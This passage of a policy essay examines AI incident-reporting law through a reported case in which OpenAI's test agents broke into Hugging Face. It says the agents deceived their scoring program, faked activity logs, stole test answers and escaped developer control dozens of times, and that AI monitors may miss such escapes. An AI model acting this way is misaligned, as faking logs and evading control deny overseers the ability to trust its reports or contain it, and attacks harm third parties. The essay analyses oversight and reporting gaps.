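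In July, two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had reached a more cautious conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They found that the attack plainly fell outside the three categories that require harm, since it injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. That left the deception category, which applies only if an incident meets all of several conditions.

The evidence of deception has become stronger since Arnold and Llerena noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators' report in late August established that the agents had tried to deceive the program that scored them, and Mission Local adds that they faked parts of their activity logs. Deceiving a scoring program might not count as evading "controls or monitoring", but faking a log comes much closer. The exception for evaluations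 probably does not apply.

The hardest question is whether the attack showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that stealing answers to a test is very different from killing 50 people. A critic could reply that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as two routes to catastrophe, and that hundreds of agents had just done both. The state's reading was reasonable on the facts known on 10 August and is harder to defend after the investigators' findings, but no court has settled the question.

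This uncertainty is itself a defect. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it knows whether it owes a report, although reports are meant to let others find out about such things. The developer also makes that judgement alone. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

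European lawyers don't agree either. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026) describes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* a case in which OpenAI may have reported more than the Act required. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". One company can thus report too much in one case and too little in another, as one would expect if the threshold is vague.

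Besides using reports, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. It did so after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a similar step by issuing subpoenas, then sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

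The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It describes the company's subpoena responses as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes a further allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed.

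OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement to CNBC, which Smalley quotes, the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The independent report was unusually informative, but OpenAI restricted the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

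The state has not yet proved its allegations, and nobody has published a list of the 80 incidents. They may range from an agent opening the wrong website to serious break-ins. Even so, judging by that figure, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been an extreme case of something OpenAI had seen many times. SB 53 gave the state no clear right to hear about the milder cases. According to Smalley, the suit relies on California's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, which are much older and were not written for AI.

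OpenAI's complaint also has some merit. Arnold and Llerena warned that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that disclose more will attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from tests, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had no such cases. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce the disadvantage for companies that disclose more.

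Someone has to notice a loss of control before anyone can report it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. Johnson reports that METR, the non-profit whose staff helped investigate the attack, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If those systems fail to detect an escape, the developer won't know there is anything to report. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report, but the state has to review only developers' reports.

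### Reporting near misses

In aviation, for example, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok) credits the system with contributing to a 95% fall in deaths on commercial flights over two decades. Better aircraft, training and navigation must also have contributed, and it is hard to separate the effects.

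Near misses matter most for failures that are too rare or too destructive to learn from directly. If one escape in 100 leads to serious harm, a developer that recorded every escape would on average see 99 harmless ones before the first harmful one. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If that is true, a report in June might have led someone outside the company to ask whether the tests should continue.

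Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. To limit the burden, developers could report most of these periodically and give rapid notice only of the most severe events. Arnold and Llerena also warn that a developer required to report what its own risk assessments find could avoid reporting by assessing less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for those assessments.

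Whether trivial reports would overwhelm regulators depends heavily on what counts as reportable. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, and an analyst needed a day for each, four analysts could read them all. If every unauthorised action were reportable, and agents took them as often as in AISI's July trials, a single test with 30,000 agents could produce 2,500 reports. Grouping similar cases would make that many reports manageable, and including the number of trials would let the regulator calculate a rate.

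*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself had asked the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, but nobody can check how officials would have interpreted the bill.

### Failures without an owner

Reporting duties nearly always fall on one company and concern its own product, so they work badly for failures that arise when products interact. Neither the landlord nor the contractor whose AI agents came into conflict over a boiler would have had an incident to report, because each agent was following instructions. New York's law also expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for the harm.

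Sector rules can divide the evidence further. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights duties, and manufacturers report other harm under existing device rules. Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance treats critical infrastructure and other sectors with equivalent duties the same way. This spares companies from reporting twice, but if one faulty model caused problems in both hospitals and power stations, the reports would go to different authorities and someone would have to combine them.

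In 2025, Gupta and colleagues proposed a remedy for finance, where banks and trading firms already report many failures to their regulators, but confidentially. The public databases of AI incidents depend largely on volunteers and news stories. When the researchers searched them in December 2024, several known algorithmic-trading incidents were missing. The databases also omitted the plunge in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024, which an International Monetary Fund official thought AI-driven trading might have influenced.

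Under their proposal, only regulators would enter incidents into a global database, part of which would be open to the public. Entries would give percentages instead of amounts of money and leave out the time of each event, to protect firms' secrets and avoid panic. The researchers would also like regulators to collect near misses, such as an algorithm that comes close to a prohibited limit. After an incident, a firm would preserve a record of the algorithm's logic, any unusual inputs and any human intervention, much as a flight recorder does.

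The evidence for this design is thin. Gupta and colleagues tested it on 2,999 invented incidents, modelled on published cases, and found clusters that resembled market manipulation and cross-border risks. Software often finds such patterns in invented data because the people who made the data put them there. The trial shows that the software can sort reports, but it does not show that real reports would contain enough information to warn anyone.

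Leaving out the time would also remove the best clue to an interaction failure. Suppose a fund in London reports that its algorithm sold unusually fast, and a bank in Tokyo reports that its algorithm stopped buying. The two firms may have been part of one crash if both events happened within the same second, but the events are probably unrelated if they happened in different months. Without times, regulators couldn't distinguish these cases. They could keep exact times in a confidential version of the reports and remove them only from the public one, though they would then have to share sensitive data with foreign counterparts.

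A simpler way to catch some of these failures is to require reports from the platforms where AI systems interact. US futures exchanges must promptly tell their regulator about significant disruptions, whichever trader caused them. An online marketplace for AI agents could have a similar duty, since its operator can see both sides of a conflict between two agents. Agents that deal with each other directly by email have no such host, so their owners may discover a failure only when someone affected by it complains, such as a tenant whose boiler still isn't working.
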